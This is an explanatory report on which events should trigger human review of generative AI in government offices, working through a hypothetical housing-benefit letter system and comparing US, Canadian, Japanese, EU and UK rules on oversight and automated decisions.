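# Which events should force human review of generative AI in public administration

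## What an escalation trigger is

An escalation trigger is a defined event or condition that requires an office to send a case, output or action to a person for review before it takes effect, or to reopen it afterwards. Public bodies now use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content, for work that officials used to do themselves. They need escalation triggers because few offices have the staff to check everything the software produces.

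Government use of AI is growing quickly. In New Zealand, 59 public organisations reported 545 uses of AI of all kinds in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, twice the 272 in the previous round. Staffing has not kept pace everywhere. At a conference in October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection still wanted people in the loop.

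*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of studies on running machine-learning systems, notes that constant expert review costs money, tires the experts and produces inconsistent judgements. It recommends "selective human oversight" but leaves open when to call a person in, which cases should come first and who should review them.

### What generative AI does in a government office

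Public administrations use generative AI mostly to work with text. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a set of eight case studies for the European Commission's research centre, includes several examples. Norway's welfare agency is piloting generative AI to draft caseworkers' letters and summarise regulations, Italy's social security institute has put virtual assistants on its website, and Commission departments are trying it for translation and policy analysis. The Commission has also explored "smart drafting", which reuses past replies when an official answers a similar complaint (Weerts, 2025, *Generative AI in public administration in light of the regulatory awakening*). Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and questionnaires (Graham, 2026,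 *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*).

AI agents do more than produce text. They select software tools and act through them with little human involvement, for example to look up a record, fill in a form or start a payment. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) describes an ordering system in which one agent finds that a stored price is out of date and uses a second agent to fetch the current one. Because an agent's action may take effect immediately, an official may not be able to stop it the way they could stop a bad draft before sending it.

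Some of this use is unofficial. In a survey from early 2024 that Mikalef and colleagues cite, 30% of public managers were already using ChatGPT or similar tools at work, and public servants often do so without formal approval. A trigger built into an office's own software cannot catch text that an official drafted in a private account. Even official use may lack published rules. Stein reports in *Hi, how can I help?* (2026) that the London borough of Lewisham gave its staff Copilot without a published AI policy.

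Governments have long automated decisions using fixed rules. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, which covers 200 government uses, distinguishes these systems from machine learning and from generative AI, whose use is still limited. The distinction matters for triggers because each kind of system fails differently.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. A fixed rule like this can do enormous harm, but it treats identical files identically, so an investigator who finds the fault can trace the cases it affected. A risk score is less transparent, but its output is still simple. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017, rated each suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. An auditor can count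 how often each of these ratings proves wrong.

A generated letter has no fixed form. A language model builds text from what is likely to follow, given its training data and the material in front of it, so it can produce a statement that is plausible but false. The error may be in a single sentence of an otherwise correct page, and good prose is not evidence of accuracy. Most systems also choose words with some randomness, so two runs on the same file may differ in wording and occasionally in substance. An office can set a threshold on a risk score, but a generated letter has no score unless someone builds a method to produce one.

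### Where a person can step in

The first opportunity for human review comes before deployment, when an office decides whether to use a system, for which tasks, and after what tests. The people who make that decision have not seen any of the thousands of later cases it will govern.

Approval before an output takes effect comes later and concerns one case at a time. An official reads the draft, then signs it, changes it or holds it back. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers that supervision may matter most at this stage, because the operator can still prevent the harm. But officials can sign a draft without checking it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Robodebt as a warning. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, yet many processed them without proper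 review, under targets that rewarded volume. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong, also weakens review.

Monitoring during operation covers the system as a whole. Staff follow error reports and samples of past outputs, and they can halt the system if something looks wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the authority to "stop the line" without fear of reprisal and a set sampling rate for decision logs, such as 10%. Chatbots depend heavily on monitoring because nobody can approve each reply before the user sees it. The UK Government tells departments to compensate for this with full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool and a way for users to report a problem and prompt a human review.

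Finally, a person can review a case after a complaint or appeal. By then the output has taken effect, and the review depends on the affected person knowing that something is wrong. Review may also depend on the kind of act. Weerts distinguishes binding individual decisions, such as the grant of a subsidy, from acts that bind nobody outside the administration, such as preparatory drafts or an official's answer to a question. People have legal remedies against binding decisions, but courts in principle do not review the other acts. Someone who never applies for a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told them they were ineligible may have no decision to appeal.

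### Use-level and case-level triggers

An office sets a use-level trigger once for a whole system or type of use, such as "An official reads every letter about benefit eligibility." Because every output then goes to a person, the office only has to classify the use correctly and doesn't need to detect which outputs require review. However, officials have to spend time on even the plainest letters.

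An office applies a case-level trigger to each case, output or action. Examples are low confidence in a draft and an irreversible step by an agent. Case-level triggers save reviewers' time, but the office must be able to recognise the cases that need review. A referral sends a case to a human reviewer, an official who checks the output and has the authority to change it. The referral rate is the share of cases sent. A missed case is one that needed review but that no trigger referred.

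A council might combine the two levels by exempting the translation of public leaflets from review and applying case-level triggers only to letters that decide claims. However, the EDPS advises institutions that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production until they have fixed it, so a very high referral rate may be a reason to withdraw the system.

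An office cannot assume that software will hand over hard cases unprompted. The EDPS lists this assumption among the common false ones about oversight, because a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless its designers have built in an explicit mechanism for stopping. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, includes such a mechanism. The agent suspends the action and sends a person a description of what it was about to do, the rule that stopped it and its reasoning about whether the action was permissible.

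### Five grounds for review

Case-level triggers rest on different reasons for wanting a person to look. Five of them recur in rules and research.

**Uncertainty** means there is some sign the output may be wrong. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system in which income records conflict with what the applicant declared.

**Stakes** means the size of the harm if the output is wrong. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed system for ranking households for humanitarian aid, has a rule based on stakes: the software may queue cases for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Wrongly denying a family aid does more harm than wasting a trip on a needless check.

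**Affected rights** means that the output changes someone's legal position or affects a fundamental right, however much money is involved. An example is a disciplinary proceeding against an employee, which the EDPS includes among the decisions that more than one person should check independently.

**Novelty** means that the case is unlike those used to build or test the system. The first claim under a new regulation would qualify.

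**Irreversibility** means that nobody can undo the consequences of an act. *Metis AI* (2026) illustrates it with a keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. In public administration the act may be much smaller, such as the permanent deletion of a record.

Uncertainty and novelty affect how likely an error is, while the other three grounds concern how serious its consequences would be. The grounds overlap, but an office cannot safely drop one on the assumption that another will cover it. For example, a model may show high confidence in an unfamiliar kind of case, and a small disclosure of private information cannot be undone even though a large overpayment may be recoverable. *Think Before You Act* treats irreversibility as sufficient grounds for escalation, so a person must confirm an irreversible action even when it appears to comply with every rule. It also escalates actions that a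 rule forbids outright, but that condition is a prohibition, because an office would want the action stopped whether or not a reviewer was available.

All five grounds require someone to recognise a feature of the case in advance, but two further triggers do not. One is an objection by the affected person, which any office can register. An objection may add information missing from the file, since people usually know their own income and household better than a caseworker does. However, many people do not object because they do not notice the mistake or do not know that they can challenge it.

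The other is random selection, in which a person reviews cases chosen by chance, including cases that no trigger referred. The office can then estimate how many errors its triggers miss, though a small sample will still leave most individual errors uncorrected. The EDPS points out that if the office samples decisions it has already sent, the harm may have happened by the time anyone reads the file. The EDPS also suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. That is sensible, provided that every case keeps some known chance of selection; otherwise the sample will miss the same kinds of errors as the triggers.

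### A housing-benefit office

An imaginary British council uses a generative model to draft decision letters on claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. The model works from each claim's file, which contains the application form, the tenancy agreement, payslips and earlier correspondence. The letter states whether the claim succeeds, how much the council will pay each week, the reasons for the decision and how to challenge it. The letter goes out unless a trigger applies, in which case it waits for a benefits officer, who can compare it with the file and change it.

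A council has reasons to want such a system. *Nearly six weeks for a housing benefit decision in Swansea* (Isaac, 2026) reports that new housing benefit claims there took 39.7 days to process in spring 2026, against a target of 29. The council attributed this to staffing and to Universal Credit, which has replaced housing benefit for most people of working age. Every claim the system refers goes back in the queue for an officer.

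The table gives a case for each trigger.

| Trigger | A case it would refer |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The payslips show one income and the application form another. The draft uses the payslips without mentioning the conflict. |
| Stakes | The draft refuses a claim from a tenant whose landlord has already gone to court to evict her. |
| Affected rights | The draft refuses to backdate a claim by one week. Little money is involved, but the claimant has a legal right to a proper decision and an appeal. |
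| Novelty | The claimant lives on a canal boat and wants help with mooring fees. The council tested the model only on flats and houses. |
| Irreversibility | The draft goes to two former partners who were joint tenants, and it contains the new address of the one who moved out. |
| Objection | A claimant writes back that the letter counts a lodger who left months ago. |
| Random selection | An ordinary award letter comes up in the weekly draw. |

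Suppose a claimant has a steady job, an ordinary flat and a complete file. She earns £1,300 a month after tax, which is £300 a week. The model treats her monthly payslip as covering four weeks, calculates £325 a week, and drafts a letter awarding her too little. No documents conflict, so the draft gets a high confidence score. Housing benefit falls by 65p for each extra pound of weekly income above a set level, so the £25 error costs her about £16 a week, which the council could pay her later as arrears. A trigger for refusals and reductions would not fire, because the letter grants the claim, and neither would a trigger for unusual households.

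None of the five grounds would send this letter to human review. The calculation looks tidy, so the claimant has little reason to object. A random check might select the letter, but the officer would find the mistake only by comparing it with the payslip, because the letter itself reads well.

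## Rules in the United States, Canada and Japan that set review by type of use

In the federal governments of the United States and Canada and the national government of Japan, an agency classifies each planned use of AI before it begins, and the class determines the safeguards. An office can therefore set rules for handling a whole type of letter even if it cannot tell which individual letters are faulty. An official in the agency that wants the use usually classifies it. The three governments differ on whether that official may put a use in a lower class because a person will review the output.

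### The "principal basis" test in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Its author, Russell Vought, is director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six listed interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; and health and safety.

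OMB also lists fifteen fields in which it presumes AI is high-impact. One covers applications for critical federal benefits, loans and public housing, and decisions on whether a person keeps a benefit. Others cover hiring and dismissal, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and translation when the response is legally binding. An official who believes a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination.

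The list establishes what is at stake in a field such as housing, but an agency must still determine how much the AI contributes to a decision. OMB presumes high impact only for AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these fields, and a footnote confirms that AI can be part of the work there without meeting the definition. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought acknowledges that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, yet an agency may leave such a use without the safeguards. The memorandum does not cover systems that follow only human-written rules, so a fixed-rule scheme like Robodebt would need no classification.

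For a high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in operation, train the staff who operate it and collect feedback. It must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, "when appropriate", give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

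Neither of the two review duties requires an official to read each output before it takes effect. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, so waiting for approval would be impracticable. For letters or payments, an agency could have officials approve every case, review only uncertain ones or check a monthly sample, and defend any of these as suitable. An agency must design some form of oversight for a use labelled high-impact, but it still has to decide which cases trigger review. The appeal duty is more definite, but it helps only people who notice the error.

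Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices for a plainly high-impact use in two ways. First, a Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months for a pilot. An agency could therefore use one to decide real claims without an impact assessment, although it must apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

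### How a reviewer can take a use out of the category

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel office, gives the clearest account of what "principal basis" means in practice. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), urged agencies to use more AI in hiring and explained when they could do so without the high-impact safeguards. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and in OPM's view too many agencies had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. OPM's blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* called these agencies "overly cautious" and put the average time to hire at 87 days, compared with the government's target of 80.

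Kupor argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic of the decision and adopts the AI's work, the official's own judgement justifies the result, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. The agency can then record the use as not high-impact, and the seven practices no longer apply. Kupor adds that human oversight alone does not achieve this, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without oversight. Agencies therefore have to establish what "in fact supplies the justification".

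Résumé-screening software might find the passages that bear on a minimum qualification, summarise them and link each point to the application. This use is generally not high-impact if the official reads the whole application and would reach the same result from the documents alone. It is high-impact if officials in practice ratify the summaries, whatever the written procedure says, or if their recorded reasons merely restate the software's. A score that the official cannot trace to the applicant's answers probably remains a principal basis for the decision even if the official certifies it.

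Kupor also addresses missed cases in one setting, the checks before a final job offer. Agencies may use AI to look for missing documents or procedural errors, but officials cannot substitute the absence of a warning for their own certification.

On this reading, the same software can be high-impact or not depending on how officials behave once it is running. Kupor partly allows for this by saying that agencies should check accuracy through sampling, especially for decisions that remove an applicant from consideration. OPM's model statement for agencies also provides for a new determination if audits show that the review controls are not working. But Kupor gives no sample size, minimum reading time or expected override rate. If a use is not classed as high-impact, OMB's minimum practices do not require the agency to monitor the system or to train and assess its operators. The agency therefore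 avoids these duties by assuming that its officials examine each file properly, even though the same duties are the most likely to reveal that they do not.

In every case, agencies must still keep each hiring action documented and auditable, check that AI-assisted rankings apply veterans' preference correctly, and provide a way to seek reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the memo's clearer instructions but objected that agencies have often classed a tool as not high-impact because it does not make the decision directly. Anex-Ries said a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them can still have "a really significant impact on an outcome".

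Kupor's standard is stricter than the reasoning Anex-Ries describes, because a summary counts as a principal basis whenever officials rely on it without checking the record. But the standard works against the aim of faster hiring. Software that points to the right page saves some time, but an official who reads every application in full saves much less than one who reads only the summaries. An office trying to fill posts within 80 days therefore has a reason to read only the summaries while documenting that it read the full applications.

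Kupor's advice gives OPM's views, which are not official OMB determinations even though OPM consulted OMB. It left the test unchanged. Kupor quotes OMB's definition as it stood in April 2025 and states that M-25-21 controls in any conflict. The advice covers only hiring, but OMB's footnote applies to every field on the presumed list, so a benefits agency could make the same argument. Similarly, an organisation in Europe may add a reviewer and argue that its decisions are no longer "solely automated".

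### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government chose a wider scope. As it stood before the amendments of 24 June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covered any tool that a department used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". The Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, defined an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A system was therefore in scope even if an official made the decision. Fixed-rule systems also counted, so the directive would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The directive excluded systems in test environments.

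Before putting a system into production, the department had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores each answer. Some questions measure risk, such as what kind of decision is involved and how long its effects last. Others measure mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted experts and keeps an audit trail. The risk score is the number of risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score determines the level.

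| Level | Score | Likely impact of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

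At levels III and IV, the process also had to include specific points where a person could intervene. A department's most senior official had to approve a level III system before it could operate, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The line between levels II and III seems to depend on how easily harm can be reversed, judging by the descriptions of the levels. When an office can quickly reverse a wrong decision, a complaint or appeal will repair most of the damage. At the higher levels, the harm may outlast a successful appeal, so a person has to look at the case before the decision is made. This is consistent with the directive's definition of procedural fairness, which says that the law requires more of it as decisions become more significant and affect people's rights more deeply.

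This is a use-level trigger based on stakes and irreversibility, and unlike the American test, it has a clear consequence. Its weak points are in the scoring. A system with a raw score of 58% belongs at level III, but good mitigation answers bring it below 50% and remove the requirement for a human decision. Mitigation measures do not replace a reviewer. Consulting experts may improve a system, and an audit trail helps investigators afterwards, but neither ensures that a person reviews individual cases.

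The score also describes the system as a whole, so a benefit system at level II could refuse an unusually desperate claimant without anyone reading the file. Staff at level III and above had to complete training courses, but the rule requiring a person to make the final decision did not specify how closely that person had to examine the system's recommendation, so approving it without scrutiny would have satisfied the rule's wording.

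### Japan's High-Risk AI Project Finder

Japan has a separate rule for generative AI. The Digital Agency's guideline DS-920, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), binds national ministries, and local governments may use it as a reference. The government adopted it in May 2025 and revised it on 12 June 2026, with most of the new text in force from 1 September.

Each ministry's Chief AI Officer decides whether a planned use is high-risk, using a short questionnaire that the OECD lists in English as the "High-Risk AI Project Finder". The first version covered four factors: who would use the system, what work it would support, whether it handled confidential or personal data, and whether staff judged the output before using it.

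By January 2026 the secretariat of the Japanese government's AI advisory board had found several faults in this logic, which it set out for the board in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026).

- The finder classed uses of confidential or personal data as high-risk even when a ministry's access controls already limited the danger of a leak. Ministries expected many more such uses.
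- It treated local officials and companies like the general public, and so as high-risk users, even if they knew enough to judge the output themselves.
- It gave a low rating to minor work inside a single ministry even when nobody judged the output. The secretariat could not predict what this would mean for AI agents.
- It referred to "fault" with serious effects without making clear whose fault it meant, and it did not mention harm to businesses.

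The first two faults caused too many projects to be sent for scrutiny, and the third caused too few. The secretariat's final proposal, in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), removed the data factor from the finder and made protection of sensitive data a separate requirement. The revised finder has three questions.

1. Could a flaw in the output, such as a false statement, have serious effects in this kind of work? Examples are work that affects basic rights, safety, property or a company's business, and work that requires a professional qualification. If so, the use is probably high-risk, and the other questions do not matter.
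2. If not, who will use the system? Open use by the general public points to high risk. Ministry staff go on to the last question, and so do specified outsiders who can judge the output from their own knowledge.
3. Will those users judge whether the output is appropriate before relying on it? If they will, the use is probably low-risk. If not, it is probably high-risk.

Japan's Digital Agency now rates an email system as high-risk if it writes and sends replies without a staff check, even when the work is minor and stays within one ministry. Previously, a system used for minor work within one ministry could have received a low rating.

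In another of the agency's examples, people who register on a website use generative AI to find public services that suit them, and the system directs them to the relevant application page. The agency counts these people as specified outsiders who judge the output, and rates the use as low-risk. That rating is harder to accept, because registering on a website does not give people the knowledge to notice that a summary has left out an eligibility condition. The guideline tells officials to consider the design as a whole, including whether users can easily open the source of each statement. That would help a careful user check the services shown, but not find a suitable service that the results left out.

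If a project is rated high-risk, the Chief AI Officer must report it to the advisory board of experts, along with the measures for reducing risk and maintaining quality, and the board gives advice. The same duty applies if a change in circumstances makes an existing system potentially high-risk. The rating does not ban the project or require staff to read each output, and the ministry still decides which individual cases go to an official.

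If an error could be serious, a ministry using the finder cannot lower the rating by adding a reviewer, because the first question alone determines it. For minor work, the rating depends on whether there is a reviewer. Japan then has a version of the American problem, because the low rating rests on a promise that staff will judge the output, though less is at stake if they break it. The finder is only an aid, and a Chief AI Officer who considers the whole design may depart from its result.

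DS-920 also covers AI agents that staff build themselves, which might otherwise bypass a ministry's planning process. If a tool lets staff create agents, the ministry must either restrict those that act without anyone judging the output or require staff to report them before first use. After a system launches, the guideline depends on staff to report serious incidents, such as a false statement that harmed someone who relied on it. The Chief AI Officer passes these reports to the board. A report can prompt a ministry to re-examine a system it had rated as low-risk.

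### Rules that staff must check everything

San Francisco and the state of Georgia simply require staff to check everything a generative tool produces for them, so officials do not have to score a project or decide what counts as a principal basis. With a referral rate of 100%, no output that staff handle can become a missed case, but reading everything takes time that an office could spend on its difficult files.

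Such a rule also covers work that may never be classified. An official who asks a chatbot to polish one paragraph is unlikely to file an impact assessment first, but the duty to check still applies.

Japan combines the two approaches, since every user has a duty to check but the effort varies with the case. Under the model rules that accompany DS-920, ministry staff should check facts and sources in proportion to the risk, make sure they can explain the output themselves, and not use it if they are in doubt. The official who generated the text to save time also decides how much checking it needs.

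A duty on staff to check output has no effect when a chatbot answers the public directly or an agent acts at once, because no member of staff stands in between. An office that took a blanket rule literally could not run either system, and an office that made exceptions would need another rule to decide which were safe. An instruction to check everything also does not explain what checking involves. One official may compare each figure in a letter with the file, while another reads the letter through for tone and obvious mistakes.

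### The housing-benefit letter under each rule

To see how much these differences matter, suppose that a national agency in each country ran the imaginary council's letter scheme. The agency has to be national because the American and Canadian rules do not bind local councils, and Japan's are only a reference for them.

| Rule | Class of the letter system | Must an officer read every letter first? |
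|---|---|---|
| United States | High-impact, because the draft is the decision | No. The agency chooses "suitable" oversight and offers appeals. |
| Canada, before June 2025 | Level II or III, depending on the score | Only at level III, where a person makes each final decision |
| Japan | Probably high-risk, because errors affect people's property | No. The ministry reports the project to the advisory board. |
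| San Francisco and Georgia | None needed | Yes |

The claimant whose monthly payslip the model treated as four weeks' pay would be about £16 a week short. In the United States, her agency would have had to test the system, and a good test might have revealed that it mishandled monthly pay. If the test didn't reveal the error, her letter could go out without anyone at the agency reading it. An agency that checked a random 5% of letters would have a 95% chance of missing hers.

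In Canada the outcome would depend on which cases the department considered when it answered the questionnaire. An underpayment that the agency can correct by paying arrears fits level II. A refusal that leads to an eviction fits level III or higher, since a family may not get its home back. The same system produces both letters, and it has only one score. If the department considered mainly ordinary awards, neither claimant would have a right to a human decision.

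In Japan, the advisory board might well notice the general risk and advise the ministry to recalculate every income figure with ordinary software, which would catch this error without a reviewer. But the board would be reviewing a project plan, so it could help her only if someone had thought about monthly pay.

The American rule differs most from the others when an officer decides each claim and the model only summarises it. Canada's rule still covers the system, because the system assists the officer's judgement. In Japan the use probably remains high-risk, because the work is as serious as before. The blanket rules apply to the summary as they did to the letter. But an American agency that followed Kupor's reasoning could record the use as not high-impact, on the ground that the officer reviews the file and decides independently.

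Suppose the summary gives the claimant's weekly income as £325. An officer who opens the payslip will find that it should be £300, but one with forty claims to finish may copy the £325 into the decision and sign it. In that case the summary was a principal basis for the decision and the safeguards should have applied, but the agency's records would show the same signature as if the officer had checked the payslip.

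## Rules in the European Union and United Kingdom that set review by affected rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires an office to ask whether a decision changes a person's legal position or affects them about as seriously, and whether an official really took part in it. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote this part in 2025. The EU's newer AI Act instead classifies uses in advance, as the American and Canadian rules do.

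### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. This right applies only if three conditions are all met.

1. There is a decision about a particular person. Refusing a claim for housing benefit is a decision, while counting last month's claims is not.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances, reliability or other personal aspects, but processing can count without it.
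3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Granting, refusing or cutting a benefit has a legal effect even when the sum is small. An automatic rejection of a job application can be similarly significant.

When all three conditions are met, the organisation may not take the decision unless an exception applies. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so the person does not have to object first.

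The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR cover decisions necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law permits. Public offices depend mostly on the last one. NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on whether the article blocks AI in administration, highlights the condition that such a law must contain suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. A benefits agency needs an official in every decision unless a legislature has passed such a law.

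An office can easily tell whether a letter decides a claim. The second condition depends on whether the official who signed the letter contributed anything, which is much harder to establish.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Banks use the scores but make their own lending decisions, so SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied information for those decisions. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the question concerned cases in which the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

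In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's commentary, goes through the conditions in turn. Producing the score counted as a "decision". The automation condition caused little difficulty because the parties broadly accepted that the scoring was profiling. The effect was significant because a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

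The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted as a decision, companies could circumvent Article 22 and people would lose protection (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, connects this gap to the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people have when a decision falls under Article 22. If only the bank's act counted, SCHUFA would have had no duty under that right to explain its score, and the bank, which had the duty, did not know how the score was calculated.

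Under the judgment, whether a decision was automated depends on how far the person who signs it relies on the machine's output, so a human signature alone does not settle the question. As Verfassungsblog notes, the CJEU drew on the German court's description of how banks behave. The answer could be different for a bank that treated the score as one consideration among several.

### Whether a draft or summary could count

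SCHUFA concerned a credit score, so it does not settle how Article 22 applies to generated text. A draft refusal looks closer to a decision than a score does, since it already states the outcome and the reasons. If officers sign almost every draft refusal without opening the file, the draft would probably count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The office would then need a law that permits it to automate the decision.

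A court might still distinguish the two situations. SCHUFA involved a consumer, a bank and an outside credit agency, and much of the gap in protection came from that division. A benefits agency holds the file, the draft and the final letter itself. But a similar gap can arise within one agency. If the agency describes every letter as an officer's own decision, the claimant loses the information rights that come with an automated decision, even though the model produced it.

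Evidence of reliance would also be hard to interpret. Suppose 97 of every 100 drafts are correct. An officer who checks them perfectly will sign 97, while one who checks none will sign all 100. A court that saw only a high approval rate could not reliably tell careful officers from careless ones, and would need to know whether they had signed the three incorrect drafts.

Summaries are a harder case because they do not propose an outcome. Their influence depends on how much the official has left to decide. An officer who copies the mistaken £325 weekly income from a summary has only arithmetic left to do, so the argument from SCHUFA is strong. An officer deciding whether a tenant had a good reason for claiming late still has to use judgement, but a summary that leaves out a hospital letter could determine the answer.

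### Which public uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For most public offices, the relevant list is Annex III, which covers specified uses in education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and other fields. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including housing benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

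The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explains how to apply the list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. Under the draft, a provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". In United States federal hiring, by contrast, an official's independent review can stop a use from being high-impact.

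A provider can still exempt a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, since the system must not materially influence the decision.

| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
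|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit, how much and for how long | High-risk |
| Flags sickness-benefit claims with possible errors or signs of fraud for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim for care | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's factual questions about a healthcare claim, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
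| Finds the relevant law and internal guidelines without analysing the case | May be exempt |
| Improves the wording of a promotion report that a manager has finished | Exempt |
| Identifies which office or official should assess a benefit claim | Not on the list |

The model that drafts housing-benefit decisions would be high-risk, whether or not an officer signs the letters. A tool that only rewrites an officer's finished decision in clearer language could be exempt if it does not change the claimant's legal or economic position.

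Software that selects claims for fraud investigation is high-risk because the people selected may face delay, suspension or refusal. An office that uses AI to decide which cases need human attention may therefore have to oversee that AI as well. The Commission would assess linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents.

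The line between facts and evaluation is less reliable. The factual chatbot is exempt partly because the case handler must review the information it provides, so the Commission's classification still depends in part on a human check. If that check fails, a wrong fact can do as much damage as bad legal advice. A summary that copies the claimant's pay from her payslip resembles the exempt chatbot, but one that converts her monthly pay into £325 a week should not be exempt, because that calculation determines her award.

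General assistants raise another difficulty because officials can use them for almost anything. If a provider markets its assistant for a broad range of tasks without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other marketing promotes them. An authority that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose may itself take on the provider's duties.

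### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 14 requires a check on each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can lift this requirement in policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate. For benefit letters, the office must provide oversight but chooses which letters an officer reads.

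Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An investigator can examine whether a deployer met these duties, but they do not include a referral rate or a minimum time for reading a file.

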